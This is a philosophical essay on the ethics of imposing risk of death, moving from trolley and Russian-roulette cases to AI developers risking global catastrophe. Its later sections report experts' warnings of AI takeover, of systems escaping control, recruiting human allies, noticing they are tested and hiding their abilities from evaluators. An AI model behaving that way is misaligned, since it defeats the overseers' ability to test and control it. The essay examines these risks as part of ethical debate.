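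Nagel suggests that in cases of negligence, culpability seems to correspond to fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome. That can't be exactly right, because the seriousness of Leon's outcome is zero, so he wouldn't be culpable at all. But it explains why the careful truck driver isn't to blame for a death, since his fault is zero.

Nagel doesn't think these reactions are easy to defend. We also believe that people are responsible only for what they can control, and neither driver controlled whether a child would run into the road. If we apply that principle consistently, Petra and Leon are equally to blame, and it's hard to say what moral difference Petra's special relation to the death makes.

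Even if we accept moral luck, an agent's relation to the harm they cause isn't a good basis for a constraint on risk. When the drivers decided to skip the garage, neither knew which of them would meet a child. Giving each driver the aim of reducing the chance of a killing would bring back the problem of Kamm's bomb. Causation also doesn't distinguish carelessness from care, since the careful truck driver caused a death too. And it is sometimes less clear who caused a death than when a car hits someone. If an AI system does the damage, for example, it may be unclear whether its developer caused the death.

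If people have this relation only to harm they aim at, neither driver has it, since both would have been glad if their brakes had worked. On Nagel's account, their conduct is bad only because of the harm it was likely to do, and we could weigh that harm against the time they saved. The same is true of driving across the field in July, so a large enough benefit would justify the trip no matter how many children were playing there.

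The man on the train, by contrast, wanted Ines to be in danger, so he would have put a bullet in his revolver if he had noticed it was empty. If danger counts as an evil, his action was guided by evil even though the gun didn't fire. So Nagel's account might apply to people who endanger others on purpose, but it wouldn't apply to most people who put others at risk.

| | Caused a death | Aimed at harm | Chose to endanger someone |
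|---|---|---|---|
| Petra, who kills the child | Yes | No | Yes |
| Leon, who meets nobody | No | No | Yes |
| The careful truck driver | Yes | No | Only as much as any driver |
| The man on the train, when the gun clicks | No | Only if danger is a harm | Yes |

The reason for the constraint applies to both Petra and Leon only if it rests on people's relation to what they choose to do. Each chose to drive a car they knew might not stop, and whether a child appeared made no difference to that choice. If they had forgotten about their brakes, it would be less clear that they chose to endanger anyone, and we would have to hold them responsible for a danger they should have known about.

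This version doesn't explain why Petra has more to answer for than Leon, or why Tomas has more to complain about than Ines. To explain these differences, we could add a second relation to the harm people cause, but that relation wouldn't be what made Leon's driving wrong. The version also gives up Nagel's distinction between aiming at harm and foreseeing it. Someone who turns a trolley onto a side-track and someone who pushes the man off the bridge both choose to do something that will certainly kill a person, so we need another explanation of why only the push is wrong.

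A more serious problem is that the careful truck driver also chose to drive, knowing that driving sometimes kills people. If choosing to endanger others were enough to break a constraint, he would have broken one too. To say that Leon did wrong and the careful driver didn't, we have to decide which dangers people may choose to create. That requires asking what the agent owes to the people on the street, because we can't work out the answer from his relation to his own choices.

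Korsgaard's view is more helpful here because, although Leon didn't use anybody as a means, she says that we resent people who are indifferent to our plight much as we resent people who use us. Anyone living on the street could ask Leon how he would like it if his neighbours drove past his children with bad brakes, and he couldn't answer that he happened to meet nobody. But Korsgaard mentions indifference to explain why we have reasons to help one another, and such reasons often give way to other concerns. If Leon had skipped the garage because his passenger was having a heart attack, the people on the street might well accept that. The child in Nagel's story would have much more reason to object if you twisted his arm to get the same passenger to hospital.

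## Imposing one risk to stop five people imposing the same risk

People sometimes defend a dangerous act by saying it will stop others from doing something just as dangerous, as AI developers do when they say they are building a system to forestall rivals. The strength of this defence depends on whether the constraint on imposing risk is agent-relative. We can test this with a version of the Murder Trolley in which nobody's death is certain.

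Five gunmen stand over five sleeping strangers. Each has put one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spun the cylinder and is about to pull the trigger once. Their leader offers to call them off if you do the same to a sixth stranger, who is asleep next door and in no danger. You know that he keeps his word and doesn't care whether your gun fires. Martin Smith thinks a third party may use even extreme force to stop someone from imposing a pure risk, so on his view you could permissibly overpower the gunmen if you were able to. But you aren't able to, and the sixth stranger has done nothing to make himself liable to force.

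| | You refuse | You play |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of Russian roulette | 5 | 1 |
| Expected deaths | 5/6, or about 0.83 | 1/6, or about 0.17 |
| Chance that at least one person dies | 1 − (5/6)⁵, or about 60% | About 17% |

The ratio of expected deaths is five to one, the same as on the bridge. Portmore's test for a constraint is whether it forbids an act even when that act would prevent several morally comparable ones. In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar gives the deontologist's reason for refusing such trades: "you must attend to your own wrongdoing first and foremost".

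So if you may not play, some agent-relative constraint must forbid it. The constraint on killing could be enough, without a constraint on risk, because your round might kill the sixth stranger.

### What each rationale implies

The separateness of persons gives surprisingly little support to the sixth stranger's objection. He can complain that you gambled with his life and gave him nothing in return. But each of the other five also has only one life and faces the same one-in-six risk if you refuse. On the ex ante view, the six complaints are equally strong, and if numbers break ties, as Scanlon allows, you should impose the risk on him. Judging by outcomes doesn't support his objection either, since a death is much more likely if you refuse.

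Suppose also that nobody knows which of the six is sleeping next door. Each then has about a 14 per cent chance (5/36) of dying if you refuse and about a 3 per cent chance (1/36) if you play. All six would want you to play. To forbid playing, we have to add that endangering someone is harder to justify than failing to protect them, and separateness doesn't explain why.

Kamm's argument about inviolability applies more easily to risk. If you may play, you may expose anyone to a one-in-six risk of death when that would stop five such exposures. That permission leaves all six strangers less protected, including the five you would rescue. For the rounds that end in a click, we again need to add the claim from Ines's case that people have authority over the dangers others expose them to.

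Bruns (2021) interprets deontology as an agent-neutral theory that gives our moral standing priority over what might happen to us, and so would not call the resulting prohibition agent-relative. This disagreement is about how to classify the theory. The test is whether the theory forbids one round to stop five, and it still does.

Agent-focused rationales have different implications for this case. On Nagel's account, whether the constraint applies depends on whether danger counts as an evil, as it did for the man on the train, because you need the stranger to be in danger but would be relieved to hear a click. If the constraint rests on your special relation to what you choose to do, it applies, since you would be choosing to endanger someone, but the careful truck driver chose that too. The idea that constraints rest on what agents owe their victims works better. You owe it to the sixth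 stranger not to gamble with his life, and although you may owe the other five some help, you have no right to give up his safety for theirs.

### The same choice at one in a million

Suppose five drivers are racing through five villages, and a police driver can stop them only by speeding through a sixth. Each car has a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone. Over a million such incidents, the expected number of deaths is five if she holds back and one if she speeds. The ratio is the same as when killing one person would prevent five killings, yet hardly anyone would object to her speeding, so the prohibition no longer seems to apply.

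The constraint may get weaker as the risk gets smaller, but that doesn't explain the change. Suppose killing a person counts as much as failing to save *W* people, and let *p* be the probability that each dangerous act kills someone. The reason against acting has a weight of *pW*, and the reason in favour has a weight of 5*p*. You may act only if 5*p* is greater than *pW*. The probability cancels out, so 5 must be greater than *W*. Someone who sets *W* at 100 therefore has to forbid the police driver to speed, just as they forbid you to push the man off the bridge, because the low probability reduces her reason to protect the five villages as much as her reason not to endanger the sixth.

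Ignoring very small probabilities, a strategy Barrington discusses, doesn't help much. If a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone is too small for the police driver to consider, each racing driver's chance is too small as well. She would then have no reason to stop them, unless we add their five chances together before deciding whether to ignore the total.

A better explanation is that the constraint doesn't forbid what the police driver does. McCarthy's Sunday drive exposed Jones to the same risk for pleasure, and Lazar points out that people impose low risks of serious harm on others when they drive to the shops for chocolate. If they may impose such risks, she may certainly do so to stop five dangerous drivers. The racing drivers act wrongly because they add to the danger for no good reason and break rules that other people keep for everyone's safety. Her drive is not morally comparable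 to theirs, so by Portmore's definition this case doesn't properly test whether a constraint is agent-relative.

The police driver can also justify herself to the people in the sixth village. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* quotes Sven Ove Hansson's principle that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if and only if it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Villagers are safer if the police may chase people who race through villages. The survival lottery would also make everyone safer, so greater safety can't be enough to justify every scheme, but it helps to explain why we accept police chases. It also fits Burri's view that the size of each agent's risk doesn't explain why everyday risks are permissible.

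### Using the sixth person or endangering him as a side effect

The revolver and police car cases differ both in the probability of harm and in whether the agent needs someone to be in danger. You would aim at the sixth stranger because the leader wants him in danger. The police driver doesn't need anyone to be in danger and would prefer an empty road. To find out which difference matters, we have to change one at a time.

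In the first variation, each of the six revolvers has a million chambers and one bullet. You still may not play a round for fun, even though you may drive past Jones for fun. It also seems wrong to play a round to stop five other people from playing, though the intuition is weaker now. You would be aiming a gun at a stranger to prevent, on average, a net four millionths of a death. But it would not take much to justify the round. If the leader were going to shoot one person dead unless you played, you should probably pull the trigger.

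Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues, in *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, mention a case from Warren Quinn in which the drive is certain to kill someone, because you can reach five drowning people only by driving over a person trapped on the road. His death would be a side effect, since you would drive round him if you could. Many people still think you may not drive over him. So there is a prohibition on killing as a side effect of driving, and it disappears somewhere between a certain death and a one-in-a-million risk.

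Some side effects also seem permissible even when the death is certain, such as the death of the person on the side-track. Kamm (2024) says that defenders of a constraint on harming have to explain what it amounts to if it allows turning the trolley. One possible answer is that turning the trolley redirects an existing danger, whereas driving over the trapped man creates a new one. The revolver case has versions of both. You would create a new danger if you shot through a power cable to stop the gunmen and the bullet had a one-in-six chance of going through the wall and killing the sixth stranger. You would redirect an existing one if you pulled a lever that jammed four of the revolvers and swung the fifth towards him.

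| How you stop the five | Death is certain | One in six | One in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the sixth person | Wrong | Wrong | Probably wrong, but easy to justify |
| Create a new danger to him as a side effect | Wrong | Unclear | Permissible |
| Redirect an existing danger towards him | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |

These verdicts rest on intuition, and someone who would push the man off the bridge will reject several of them. But if they are roughly right, lowering the probability changes what you may do only in the middle row.

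The top row differs partly because the chance of using someone need not fall with the chance of harming him. Nelkin and colleagues suggest that the moral importance of intending harm might come from "special rights not to be used without our consent". With a million chambers, the sixth stranger is very unlikely to die, but you are still certain to use him. The expected benefit to the other five is almost zero. However, the gunmen are using the other five in the same way, so this right can explain why you may not play only if you may not infringe it once to prevent five infringements.

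### Three hypotheses

One hypothesis is that the constraint on risk is agent-relative at every probability but weaker at low ones. At low probabilities, a smaller benefit can override it, but you still may not break it just to prevent similar breaches. This fits the revolver cases well. With a million chambers, saving one life justifies a round, but stopping five equally safe rounds does not. The police driver is an exception only if she breaks the constraint, and there are good reasons to think she doesn't.

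Another hypothesis is that the constraint becomes agent-neutral at low probabilities, so that below some level everyone should try to keep the total risk down. The valley's residents had a rule like this when they wanted the warden to open the sluice. The hypothesis fits the case of the police driver, but repeated drives are a problem for it. If she makes a million such drives, she has about a 63 per cent chance of killing at least one person, and on average she prevents five deaths and causes one. Before she starts, making all those drives looks a lot like causing one death to prevent five, which we refuse to do on the bridge.

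Defenders of this hypothesis can reply that police forces make this trade over the years, and that most of us accept it. This reply works for police cars, but nobody would accept an agency that played a million rounds of Russian roulette on sleeping strangers with million-chamber revolvers, even if it prevented five million similar rounds. Since the risks are the same in both cases, a low probability of harm can't explain why the police force is acceptable.

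The remaining hypothesis is that there is no separate constraint on risk, only the constraint on killing, which we have to apply without knowing whether we are about to kill someone. This is the simplest view, and it explains why imposing a one-in-six risk of death is worse than imposing a one-in-a-million risk. It doesn't settle whether you may impose the one-in-six risk, because that depends on how we apply the constraint. Lazar, in *In dubious battle*, compares a cut-off with the methods of decision theory and rejects the cut-off.

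A cut-off of 0.1 per cent, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, forbids a round with six chambers but not one with a million, so it gives the same results as a constraint that becomes agent-neutral. If we multiply by the probability instead, it cancels out and both rounds are wrong as long as *W* is greater than five, just as they would be under a constraint that is agent-relative throughout.

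The disagreement is about what you have done to the sixth stranger if the gun clicks without firing. If the only constraint is on killing, you risked breaking it but didn't. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that deontologists may deny that a reckless act that luckily hurts nobody is equivalent, even in hindsight, to an act that was certain to be harmless, because the reckless person may have violated someone's rights or failed to treat her as an end in herself. Lazar's principle in *Risky Killing* likewise counts the risk against the act itself. If either view is right, a constraint on killing doesn't account for the wrong of imposing a risk that harms nobody. Ines's complaint against the man on the train is a good reason to believe that there is such a wrong.

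The agent-relative hypothesis therefore seems best for dangers that you impose on people in order to use them. The case for it is much weaker when the danger is only a side effect, and we can explain most of our judgments about such cases by asking whether the agent had a good enough reason.

### Experiments on killing with different odds

In *Beyond killing one to save five*, Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023), philosophers and psychologists at the University of California, San Diego, tested how people judge cases like these. One experiment involved Harry, who can save people from a terrorist attack only through a plan that kills a bystander. The researchers analysed answers from 110 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person read one of four versions and rated whether Harry should go ahead, from −5 (very confident that he should not)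 to 5 (very confident that he should).

| Harry's plan | Average rating | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Kill 99 people to save 100 | −2.23 | 27% |
| Kill one person to save two | 0.11 | 48% |
| Kill one person to save 100 | 2.20 | 80% |
| Take a 2% chance of killing one person to save two | 2.04 | 82% |

Someone who cares only about the number of deaths should favour all four plans, and someone who thinks killing is always wrong should reject at least the first three. Taken at face value, the figures imply that no more than 27 per cent of people fit the first description and no more than 20 per cent fit the second, so over half fit neither. The researchers think the answers are consistent with threshold deontology, the view that a constraint on killing gives way when enough is at stake. Each version had fewer than 30 people, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

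The terrorists are trying to murder people, so this story is quite similar to the Murder Trolley. Nelkin and colleagues use that fact to argue against the suggestion that people simply count a killing as worse than other deaths. Anyone who counted deaths that way would still want Harry to kill one person to prevent two killings.

The bottom two rows of the table are the most important for risk. In both, the expected number of people saved is 100 times the expected number killed, since 2 ÷ 0.02 = 100, and people responded almost identically. Ryazanov and colleagues tested this further with 616 people and a different story. Someone has accidentally fired a missile at a house, and Bob can destroy the missile with a rocket that may kill people in a field. When the rocket was certain to kill one person and save five, 86 per cent wanted Bob to fire. When it had a 1 per cent chance of killing 100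 people and would still save five, 92 per cent did. Across all versions, the probability of harm had no significant effect once the researchers held the expected number of deaths constant.

This is some evidence that people judge a risk of killing by the same standard as a certain killing, scaled down by its probability, rather than switching to a different rule when the odds are low. But the missile story doesn't test whether you may break a constraint to stop other people from breaking it, since nobody is trying to kill the people in the house. The deaths in the field are also side effects. And so many people approved of certainly killing one person that lower odds could not weaken the prohibition much.

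Uncertainty about the benefit had a very different effect. In an experiment with 603 people, 93 per cent wanted Bob to kill one person if that was certain to save five, but only 44 per cent did if 500 people had a 1 per cent chance of needing the rescue and the killing would otherwise achieve nothing. In the five gunmen case, both the harm and the benefit are uncertain. If people reacted to each uncertainty as they did in these experiments, they would be less willing to play a round than to push the man off the bridge, and less willing still with a million chambers. That would fit the revolver case but not the police car case. This is only a prediction, though, because the experiments varied the uncertainty of the harm and of the benefit separately.

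Another set of results makes the simple picture of scaling harder to accept. In *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas*, Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,019 people to eight stories. In four of them, Harry can save two people by raising four bystanders' risk of death by 25 percentage points. On average, this causes one additional death, whatever the starting risk. The average rating was 1.55 when the risk rose from 0 to 25 per cent, but −0.55 when it rose from 75 to 100 per cent.

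People seem especially reluctant to make a death certain. Nelkin and colleagues report that participants showed no significant preference between raising four bystanders' risk from 0 to 95 per cent and raising it from 95 to 100 per cent, though the first option causes 3.8 deaths on average and the second causes 0.2. They suggest that a right against having one's risk raised to 100 per cent might be more stringent than a right against having it raised to 50 per cent, but say this would need a theoretical rationale. A rationale that would satisfy four people who started out safe is hard to find. The result fits Tenenbaum's claim that a risky choice is not just a risk-weighted version of a choice under certainty, but it could also reflect an ordinary mistake about probability.

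When participants rated two rockets separately, they gave almost the same rating to one that was certain to kill one bystander and one with a 25 per cent chance of killing four. When they had to choose between the two, they tended to prefer the second. Nelkin and colleagues interpret this as a preference for spreading risk, which the ex ante view would recommend. But the four bystanders would all live or die together, so participants may instead have liked the 75 per cent chance that nobody would be killed. A third rocket that was certain to kill one of the four at random would help to separate these explanations, because it also gives each person a 25 per cent risk but leaves no chance that everybody survives.

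### What these judgments can show

The researchers use a method called reflective equilibrium, in which we adjust our general principles and our judgments about cases until they fit together. Survey answers are some of those judgments, but the researchers don't claim that a majority vote settles what is right. The answers are useful mainly for checking philosophers' claims that "most people" would agree with them.

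The wording of the questions limits even this use. Participants said whether Harry or Bob *should* act, but a constraint is about whether he *may* act. Someone who thinks killing one person to save two is permissible but not required might choose the middle of the scale, which the researchers counted as opposition.

Participants may also not believe the outcomes stated in the stories. In seven studies with 968 people, reported in *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination*, Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues found that intuition overrode the outcomes of actions even when the researchers stated them explicitly. This is a particular problem for experiments that compare certain deaths with probable ones, because if people treat a "certain" death as merely likely, the two conditions differ less than they appear to.

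In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues ran six studies with 719 people and found that which of two actions people judged morally worse could reverse depending on how the question was asked. Nelkin and colleagues have a good answer for their own two rockets, since there is no contradiction in thinking that Bob should fire either rocket rather than do nothing, and that he should fire the second if he has both. But that answer doesn't help when people rank the same two actions in opposite orders, because at least one of the rankings must be wrong. A survey about the five gunmen would therefore need to ask about the million-chamber revolver and the police car both separately and side by side. It would also need to check whether people believed that the leader would keep his word.

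## Exposing everyone to a chance of AI catastrophe

Before the Manhattan Project exploded the first atomic bomb in the Trinity test of July 1945, some of its physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, recounts that three of them investigated the danger and found it very unlikely. But according to the conclusion of the 1946 report he quotes, gaps in the argument and the evidence made further work "highly desirable".

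The atmosphere could not have ignited, so the objective probability of catastrophe was zero. The people in charge didn't know that, and they asked hardly anyone outside the project. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders, who worked at OpenAI for three years, notes that they told even Congress very little. He could still imagine accepting the test, because he thinks the evidence against ignition was overwhelming. He would have opposed it if the evidence had been much weaker, and suggests that even a one-in-1,000 chance of doom would probably have been too high. The report's last sentence leaves some doubt about whether the evidence was that strong.

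Häggström finds a similar sentence in OpenAI's 2023 report on its language model GPT-4. OpenAI wrote that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks", and it released the model anyway.

### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström imagines that you are in a taxi with two close relatives when the bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car, and you would refuse the offer. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to release a new model, GPT-5, when Häggström wrote.

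Häggström notes some differences between Altman and the taxi driver. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely a new model is to cause a catastrophe. GPT-5 might do far more good than saving five minutes, but eight billion people could die. And unlike Altman, the driver asks his passengers. Häggström thinks these differences give Altman even more reason for restraint than the driver has. He is clearly right that the failure to ask does, but the comparison of stakes is more debatable, because advanced AI might also save a great many lives.

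Nothing is perfectly safe, so some chance of catastrophe must be low enough to accept. Häggström wouldn't object to a chance of 10⁻³⁰. But a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. He doesn't want to rely on this figure, though, because decision theorists disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

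The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2023 that each of us should name the highest chance of human extinction we would accept from continued AI development. He called this limit a Faust parameter, and his is 2 per cent. If the chance is lower than that, he doesn't think the danger is a good enough reason to stop, partly because AI might protect us from other things that could wipe us out.

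Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each release separately. If each release had an independent 2 per cent chance of ending the world, we would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases, since 0.98³⁵ is about 0.49. The example of the two skiers raised the same problem for cut-offs. The reply there was that nobody could object to the combined risk, because each skier had a separate claim. That reply doesn't work here, because every release endangers the same people, and each of them can object to the total risk.

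### If nothing happens and if everyone dies

Häggström argues from the size of the danger and the lack of consent, but doesn't say what makes killing wrong. We therefore have to apply the three rationales ourselves to find out whether exposing people to this danger violates their status in the way murder does. Suppose a company releases a system that, on the company's evidence, has a real chance of escaping control and killing everyone. We need to consider both the case where the system never harms anyone and the case where it kills everyone.

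| | If nothing happens | If everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| **Separateness, judged by prospects** | Anyone whose prospects got worse has a complaint | The same people have the same complaint |
| **Separateness, judged by outcomes** | Nobody has a complaint | Everyone has lost the only life they had |
| **Inviolability** | Disregard, if status includes authority over dangers | Disregard and loss |
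| **Harm the agent causes** | None | Depends on whether the company caused what the system did |
| **Harm the agent aims at** | None | None |
| **What the agent chooses to do** | The company endangered everyone | The company endangered everyone |

On Kamm's account, the release doesn't lower anyone's status, whether or not catastrophe follows, but the company may still disregard that status. If nothing happens, the company's victims are in much the same position as Ines, except that many of them know about the danger and may be afraid. We again have to add that people have authority over the dangers others expose them to before we can say that the company disregarded their status. Even if everyone dies, the victims differ from the man on the bridge, because the company had no use for their deaths.

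Kamm's question about permissions leads to a broader objection. If a company may risk everyone's life whenever its directors think the likely benefits are large enough, then each of us is someone whose life strangers may risk on their own judgment. That would be true even of people who die before anybody builds a dangerous system. Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined the AI company Anthropic in November 2025, seems to have a similar concern in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He thinks private companies should never have the power to expose all of humanity to such a danger, partly because of who would be deciding. Ideally, he would deny governments that power too, though he is less sure that this is feasible.

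The separateness of persons provides a weaker objection to risking extinction than we might expect. Nozick's complaint was that one person loses and other people gain. If everyone dies, each death is just as bad for the person who dies, as in Steuwer's case of the gas that might kill every Californian, but nobody unfairly bears a loss for someone else's benefit, and nobody is left to pay compensation. On this rationale, the strongest complaint is about people's prospects before the outcome, and it belongs to those who share the danger but can expect little of the benefit.

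Agent-focused rationales face a further complication because an AI system acts between the company and any victims. Suppose a landlord hires a night guard and gives him keys to every flat, believing there is a one-in-ten chance that he is a murderer. If the guard kills the tenants, he is their murderer and the landlord isn't. But the landlord wronged the tenants by hiring him, and it would be strange to deny this if the guard turned out to be harmless. An AI company also trains its system, so it is more responsible for the system's character than the landlord is for the guard's.

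The chain could be even longer. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports a warning by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that an AI system resisting human control could recruit human allies and play people off against one another, so some of the killers might be human. Each extra link makes it less clear that the company killed anyone, but the company chose to endanger people before the first link. So if the agent's special relation is to what she chooses to do, it doesn't matter for this purpose whether an AI system is an agent or only a complicated device, like a bomb.

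### Risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that building AI far better than people at science and medicine is more like "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal" than like Russian roulette. Disease, ageing and other tragedies kill 170,000 people a day, and everyone now alive will die within a few decades if nothing changes.

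His simplest model compares building superintelligence at once with never building it. He assumes the average person alive today has 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. People would then live another 1,400 years on average, based on the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true when *x* is below about 97 per cent.

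This is the ex ante argument for the children's vaccine on a much larger scale, and it contains no constraint on killing. We can add one by supposing, as before, that a killing counts a hundred times as much as a failure to save. Success then gives each person 1,360 extra years, while failure takes away 40, which count as 4,000. The highest acceptable risk falls to 1,360 ÷ (1,360 + 4,000), or about 25 per cent. The table also gives the results if success adds only twenty years.

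| | Success gives people 1,400 years | Success gives people 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| **Killing counts the same as failing to save** | 97% | 33% |
| **Killing counts a hundred times as much** | 25% | 0.5% |

Even with a strong constraint, the argument for launching superintelligence could still hold at a fairly high risk of catastrophe if people would live for 1,400 years, but that assumes a lot about medicine. The model also leaves out the option of waiting until superintelligence is safer. Bostrom adds this option in later models, where the best policy is often to move quickly until the technology is ready and then pause for months or a few years before using it fully.

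As Bostrom acknowledges, people's interests conflict over whether to wait. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent now and would be 5 per cent in ten years. A young woman has a 99 per cent chance of living that long, so waiting raises her chance of benefiting from 80 per cent to 0.99 × 0.95, or 94 per cent. A man of 85 has perhaps a 20 per cent chance of living another ten years, so waiting reduces his chance from 80 per cent to 19 per cent. He would lose much more by waiting than she would gain, so if we compare their complaints by prospects, as Frick does, we should launch now for his sake.

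That conclusion is hard to accept. The launch gives a man a better chance of a cure, but if it goes wrong, it kills a woman who could have waited. She is like Daniel, the older boy who takes a vaccine to protect other people's babies. Comparing prospects treats her being killed and his not being cured as the same kind of loss, and defenders of a constraint deny that they are.

Bostrom considers only people alive today. In a reply to comments on the paper, he wrote that he wouldn't endorse this standpoint all things considered, though he thinks it may be part of a better one. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström doubts that this standpoint reflects even what existing people want. He suspects that most of us would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to a thousand.

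### Asking eight billion people

Häggström also complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. The comparison with surgery makes this omission more noticeable. A surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, even if the operation would add decades to her life. If she consents, nobody thinks the surgeon should give her possible death a hundred times its normal weight. So consent helps determine which row of the table we should use.

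It is not obvious how eight billion people could give consent. Sven Ove Hansson, whom Häggström cites, argues that anything less than a veto for every person isn't informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". But Häggström accepts that such a veto would in effect forbid any project that affects many people. In 2025 he therefore asked for democratic consent from well-informed voters, and in his reply to Bostrom he asks for agreement from a solid majority of the world's population.

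A majority can't consent for everyone else, just as the other passengers couldn't have consented for Ines. If each of us has authority over the dangers others expose us to, a vote doesn't cancel the claims of those who vote no. But people still need a fair way to decide about dangers that nobody can escape alone, and a vote is fairer than a decision by the person who stands to profit. Saunders recommends at least involving people without money or power at stake, and ideally people outside the United States.

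If there is a constraint on killing, you need a person's permission to endanger her, but you don't need her permission to refrain from endangering others for her benefit. Under that constraint, a pause in AI development wouldn't require everyone's consent, because it would leave many old and sick people to die but wouldn't kill them.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a statement, signed by tens of thousands of people, that calls for a ban on building superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and a scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. Carlsmith explained that he hadn't signed, mainly because he wanted to think about what kind of public support an otherwise safe technology should need. His hesitation seems reasonable. We don't usually require a vote on a harmless invention, but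 the reason for asking everyone is much stronger while the invention might kill them.

### Whether the chance is small

Most examples that make it seem permissible to endanger people for ordinary benefits involve tiny risks, such as McCarthy's one-in-a-million Sunday drive. In November 2026 Christiano began a series of lectures in Toronto by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He used to lead OpenAI's work on making AI do what people intend, and had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, Christiano meant that AI systems would be in charge on Earth as humans are today, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person fighting the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

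The following week, Christiano told Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that the risk over the next year looked more like 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that he put the chance over three years near 50 per cent if AI companies take no proactive steps.

Other estimates are also far above one in a million. Häggström reports that in 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a range of 10 to 25 per cent, which includes the one-in-six chance of Russian roulette. Carlsmith thinks AI has at least a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity's entire future. *An International Agreement* says that many experts put the chance of human extinction at around 10 per cent.

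These figures are informed judgments about something that has never happened. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, write that there is no scientific consensus on the probability, and that most of the experts who warn about extinction don't claim it is likely. A takeover might not kill everyone. But even if only one takeover in ten did, and Christiano is right about the next year, each of us would face about a 1 per cent chance of dying within twelve months, which is the risk you refused in the taxi.

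Better evidence might lower the estimates, but it is hard to get. AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities before release. Häggström points out that a model clever enough to be dangerous might also be clever enough to hide what it can do, so the tests work only if the model is already trustworthy. Gibbs quotes Christiano's remark that systems "can become aware that they are being tested", and he says they already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator wants.

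Without an agreed probability of catastrophe, we can't apply a cut-off or weight the harm by its probability. Druzin and colleagues turn to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious and irreversible harm. They argue that this principle, together with the human right to life, already obliges states to regulate the danger of extinction from AI. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) uses the principle to ask whether we should build artificial general intelligence at all, before asking how to make it safe. Bostrom and Aaronson would reply that going without AI has irreversible dangers too. Also, a state's duty to protect people isn't a constraint on developers, since the state could have that duty even if doing harm were morally no different from failing to prevent it.

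Still, if the estimates are even roughly right, AI companies can't defend the risk they impose the way an ordinary driver can. No government would let a firm build a medicine plant that had a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the nearest town, however cheap the medicines were. The firm couldn't defend itself by saying it didn't want anyone to die. To justify building superintelligence now, people have to claim either that the benefits are as large as Bostrom suggests or that someone worse will build it if these companies don't.

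### Building before someone more reckless does

Carlsmith doesn't believe that medical and economic benefits currently justify the danger for any developer, including his own employer. He thinks the only viable justifications appeal to the possibility that somebody else will build superintelligence anyway. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi reports that Amodei argues similarly in a 2026 essay that others will go ahead regardless.

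This sounds like playing one round of Russian roulette to stop five gunmen, which an agent-relative constraint forbids. But the sixth stranger was safe until you aimed at him, whereas a careful developer endangers people whom a reckless one is already endangering. A closer comparison is a gunman who is about to fire once at Ines with a five-chamber revolver that has one bullet in it. He will leave if you instead fire at her once with a twenty-chamber revolver that also has one bullet. Doing so would cut her risk from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, and if she woke up she would probably ask you to do it.

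None of the three rationales clearly forbids this. You wouldn't be sacrificing Ines for anyone else. You would be doing what she would almost certainly choose, which respects her authority over her own life as far as you can while she is asleep. You would have to aim a gun at her, which would trouble Nagel. But on Korsgaard's view you could justify it to her, just as Jim could justify shooting a villager who volunteered. A developer who really could take the place of a more reckless one would therefore have a much better defence than someone who endangers a sixth stranger.

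The defence depends on the careful developer replacing the reckless one. Suppose again that the careful developer's system has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone and the reckless developer's has a 20 per cent chance. If the careful developer enters the race and the reckless one carries on anyway, the chance that at least one system kills everyone is 1 − 0.95 × 0.80, or 24 per cent. Entering therefore reduces the danger only if it has at least a 21 per cent chance of stopping the reckless developer. If competition also makes the reckless developer hurry, so that its risk rises to 30 per cent, the required chance rises to 47 per cent. The defence also requires everyone to be right about which developer is the careful one.

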